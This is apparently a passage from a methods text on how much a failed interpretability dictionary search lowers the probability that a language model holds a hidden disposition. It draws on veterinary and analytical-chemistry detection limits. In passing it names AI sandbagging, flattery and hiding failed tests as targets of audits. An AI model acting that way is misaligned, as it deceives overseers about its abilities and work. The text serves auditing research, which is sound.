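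Veterinary researchers use the same kind of chain to judge whether a country is free of a disease. Wahlström, Isomursu and colleagues (2011), in *Combining information from surveys of several species*, assessed the evidence that Finland had no fox tapeworm. For an infected pig at slaughter, their most likely values were a 0.1 chance that an inspector notices the damage, 0.2 that the inspector sends a sample, and 0.4 that the laboratory identifies the parasite. Multiplied together, these give a 0.008 chance of detecting the infection. They assumed that if the parasite were in the country, it would infect 0.01% of pigs. Inspecting 26,500 pigs over ten years would then have had only about a 2% chance of finding it.

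Experienced biologists dissecting voles had a 90% chance of spotting an infection, and the assumed infection rate in voles was 0.24%. Dissecting 800 voles in 2009 alone therefore gave an 82% chance of detecting the parasite if it was present. With all the surveys combined, the probability that Finland was free of the parasite rose from a prior of 50% to 98%. This conclusion depends on the assumed infection rates. If only 0.024% of voles had been infected, the chance of detection from those 800 would have been 16%. The conclusion from a failed dictionary search likewise depends on how rare the researchers assume the disposition to be.

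### False alarms

These calculations assume no false alarms. Wahlström and colleagues made the same assumption, reasoning that follow-up tests would eliminate false positives. In a dictionary search, the searcher follows up by checking each suspicious latent until they can confirm or dismiss it. They will wrongly dismiss some, which lowers the probability of recognition.

False alarms are likely without such checks because a wide dictionary contains many chance matches. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study of models that deliberately underperform, describes a case where an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B model's most active latent on a set of evaluations concerned refusing unethical requests, although the model had not explicitly refused anything. Auditors might have taken this as a sign of deliberate underperformance.

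False alarms also weaken a negative result if they count towards the measured hit rate. Suppose searchers report a finding in 21% of models with the disposition and in 10% of models without it. A search with no finding then lowers the 10% prior to 8.9%, compared with 8.1% if searchers never reported a finding in models without the disposition. If they reported a finding equally often in both groups, a negative result would not change the prior.

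### How many planted cases a claim needs

Researchers can measure $d$ directly by planting the disposition in a series of models and counting how often the search finds it. Each model tests all three steps at once. If the search finds the disposition in all $n$ models, researchers can claim a hit rate of at least $p$ with 95% confidence only if $p^n$ is 0.05 or below, as with the test concepts earlier.

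| Claimed hit rate | Cases needed with no misses | Cases needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 5 | 8 |
| At least 80% | 14 | 22 |
| At least 90% | 29 | 46 |
| At least 95% | 59 | 93 |

A claim of a 95% hit rate requires the search to find all 59 of 59 cases. If it misses one, the result supports a hit rate of only about 92%, and claiming 95% with one miss would have required planning 93 cases from the start. Researchers who plan 59 cases and add 34 more after a miss give the method two chances to pass. A method with a true hit rate of exactly 95% would pass this two-stage test 7.5% of the time, compared with less than 5% for either test alone.

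The cases also have to be independent. AuditBench, the largest set of planted behaviours described above, has 56 models but only 14 behaviours. Finding the planted behaviour in all 56 models would support a hit rate of nearly 95% if the models were independent. If versions of the same behaviour tend to be found or missed together, the evidence is closer to 14 out of 14, which supports a hit rate of 81%.

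Even a perfect score on planted dispositions applies only to dispositions like them. Laboratories have the same problem with samples. Eurachem/CITAC's *Quality in Analytical Chemistry* (2026) explains that a result cannot be related to the original material if the portion tested does not represent it, however good the method. Armbruster and Pry similarly require low-concentration samples to behave like patient specimens.

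For a dictionary search, planted cases should resemble the target in three ways:

- **Frequency.** A model that flatters users in every conversation provides no test of finding an act that occurs once in 100,000 conversations.
- **Trigger.** If the planted behaviour responds to a condition that the test inputs happen to contain, the test overstates the chance of finding one whose condition nobody thought to include.
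- **Training history.** A behaviour planted by brief, narrow fine-tuning may be easier to find than one that developed over months of varied training. It also matters whether the dictionary's training came before or after the disposition appeared.

Researchers can control the frequency and trigger of a behaviour they plant. Reproducing a commercial model's training history is far more expensive, so training history will probably remain the weakest part of the comparison.

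### "Not detected" instead of "absent"

Testing laboratories avoid reporting that a substance is absent. *The edge of reason* (2019), a brief from the Royal Society of Chemistry's Analytical Methods Committee, describes a reading that a blank could plausibly produce as "not detected". Such a reading supports the inference, with at least 95% confidence, that the true concentration is below the detection limit. The 95% is the test's detection rate at the limit. The probability that the concentration is below the limit is a different quantity, because it also depends on the prior.

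A position paper from the German Chemical Society (GDCh) gives the wording for a test report as "< 0.01 mg/kg (n. d.)", with "n. d." meaning "not detectable". Similarly, a 2013 European regulation on scrapie, a disease of sheep and goats, replaced the category of countries "free" of classical scrapie with one for countries at "negligible risk". *Evaluation of the application of Slovenia* explains that the change was made because freedom from the disease is so difficult to demonstrate.

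The words "not detected" are of little use without a number. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *What should be done with results below the detection limit?* (2001) calls them the worst way to report a result, because they contain "hardly any information". In its example, one laboratory detects a banned substance, and a second laboratory with older equipment tries to confirm the finding but detects nothing. The results are compatible, since the second laboratory has a higher detection limit, but the authorities can't act on an unconfirmed finding. Similarly, if a team using a dictionary with a million latents failed to confirm a finding from a dictionary with 34 million, that would be weak evidence against the finding.

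The same brief recommends reporting the value found, however low, with its uncertainty. The equivalent for a dictionary would be to publish the scores of the best-matching latents, even when they are below the threshold, alongside the scores from blank searches. Other researchers could then apply a different threshold.

The phrase "below the limit" needs care because a dictionary's 95% point covers only whether a latent exists, not whether it fires or whether the searcher recognises it. A more accurate statement would be: "We found no latent for hiding failed tests. The same search found 20 of 20 planted cases with a similar trigger and frequency, which supports a hit rate of at least 86% with 95% confidence."

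### What a report should contain

*From Approximation to Emergence* lists several reasons why a search might find no clean latent for something the model does represent. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, dictionary size, sparsity penalty or dataset. The textbook adds that negative results are most informative when researchers state their search procedure and metrics precisely. A report on a dictionary search would need to state at least the following:

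| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Rule for a hit | The threshold, the largest group of latents allowed and the mix of test texts |
| Blank | The type and number of blank searches, and how many gave an apparent hit |
| Alive latents | Their number, the size of the token sample and the minimum firing rate for counting one as alive |
| Body of text | The text used to count concept frequencies, and its relation to the dictionary's training text |
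| 95% point | The estimate, its confidence interval and the kind of concept tested |
| Sensitivity on paraphrases | The figure for latents about as rare as the target, with their firing rate on unrelated text |
| Planted cases | Every case tried, including misses, with its frequency, trigger and training method |

Elvidge, Heung and colleagues (2026) provide a good model in *Analytical and clinical validation of Ion Torrent™ Oncomine™ Dx Express Test*. They validated a genetic test that helps doctors choose a breast cancer treatment. They required in advance a false positive rate below 1% for each mutation, and ran 144 tests on tumour samples without the mutations. They tested 20 replicates at each of several dilutions to find the 95% point. They also listed the mutations that the test can't detect, including most of the relevant types in one gene. A dictionary report could likewise list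 the layers, languages and triggers that the search did not cover.

In *Performance characteristics of the first Food and Drug Administration (FDA)-cleared digital droplet*, Shelton, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2022) report that their leukaemia test gave a weak signal in three of 144 tests on blood samples without the marker. All three came from one sample, so 144 overstates the number of independent blanks. After fitting the detection limit, they verified it with 320 tests on newly prepared samples. Researchers could likewise verify a dictionary's detection limit on concepts that they had not used to fit the curve.

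A report should also separate negative results from invalid ones, as *Technology-Related Trace Elements in Paediatric Scalp-Hair Biomonitoring* recommends for measurements of metals in hair. If a dictionary search misses an easy case planted as a control, the procedure is faulty, and the search's failure to find the real target shouldn't count as a negative result.

### False reassurance and false precision

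Stating a number helps because readers will otherwise supply their own. "We found no deceptive latents" sounds like a clean result, and few readers would guess that it might mean a reduction from 10% to 8%. An inexact number can still be useful. Stone and colleagues say that search planners often have to use subjective detection probabilities because nobody has tested the equipment on the object they are looking for.

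The objection is that a number measured on one kind of target can be mistaken for evidence about another. The 95% point is easiest to measure for names of cities or chemical elements. If researchers used 0.95 from such a test as the probability that a latent exists for a disposition, and the other two steps also had probabilities of 0.95, they would report that a failed search lowers the probability of the disposition from 10% to 1.6%. If the true probability that a latent exists were 0.3, the correct figure would be 7.5%, almost five times as high. The test could also understate that probability, because a disposition may reuse latents for common concepts, as the toxic persona did in GPT-4o.

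Chik, Schmidt and Emelko (2018), in *Learning Something From Nothing*, criticise the practice in microbiology of reporting a litre of water as containing "<1" microbe per litre when a test finds none. The convention comes from chemistry, where chance in sampling hardly matters because samples contain trillions of molecules, but it matters a great deal when there are so few microbes. Chik et al. calculate that, even if the test never overlooks a microbe in the sample, there is a probability of about 37% that the true concentration is above one per litre, assuming that all concentrations were equally likely beforehand.

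They also show that an average recovery rate can hide a much worse detection limit. If a test recovers 40% of microbes every time, it needs 11.5 microbes per litre for a 99% chance of finding at least one. If recovery averages 40% but varies between samples, the test can need 32.5 microbes per litre for the same chance. A dictionary's average hit rate could be misleading in the same way if the dictionary covers some kinds of concept well and others badly.

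On balance, a stated limit is useful if researchers label it with what they measured. A report should present a 95% point measured on city names as a limit for city names. A claim about dispositions should rest on planted cases or, if there are none, on a range of assumed probabilities. Nobody has measured the probability that a latent exists for a disposition. If it could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the other two steps each have a probability of 0.95, a failed search lowers a 10% prior to somewhere between 9.2% and 2.0%, so the conclusion depends heavily on the unmeasured probability.
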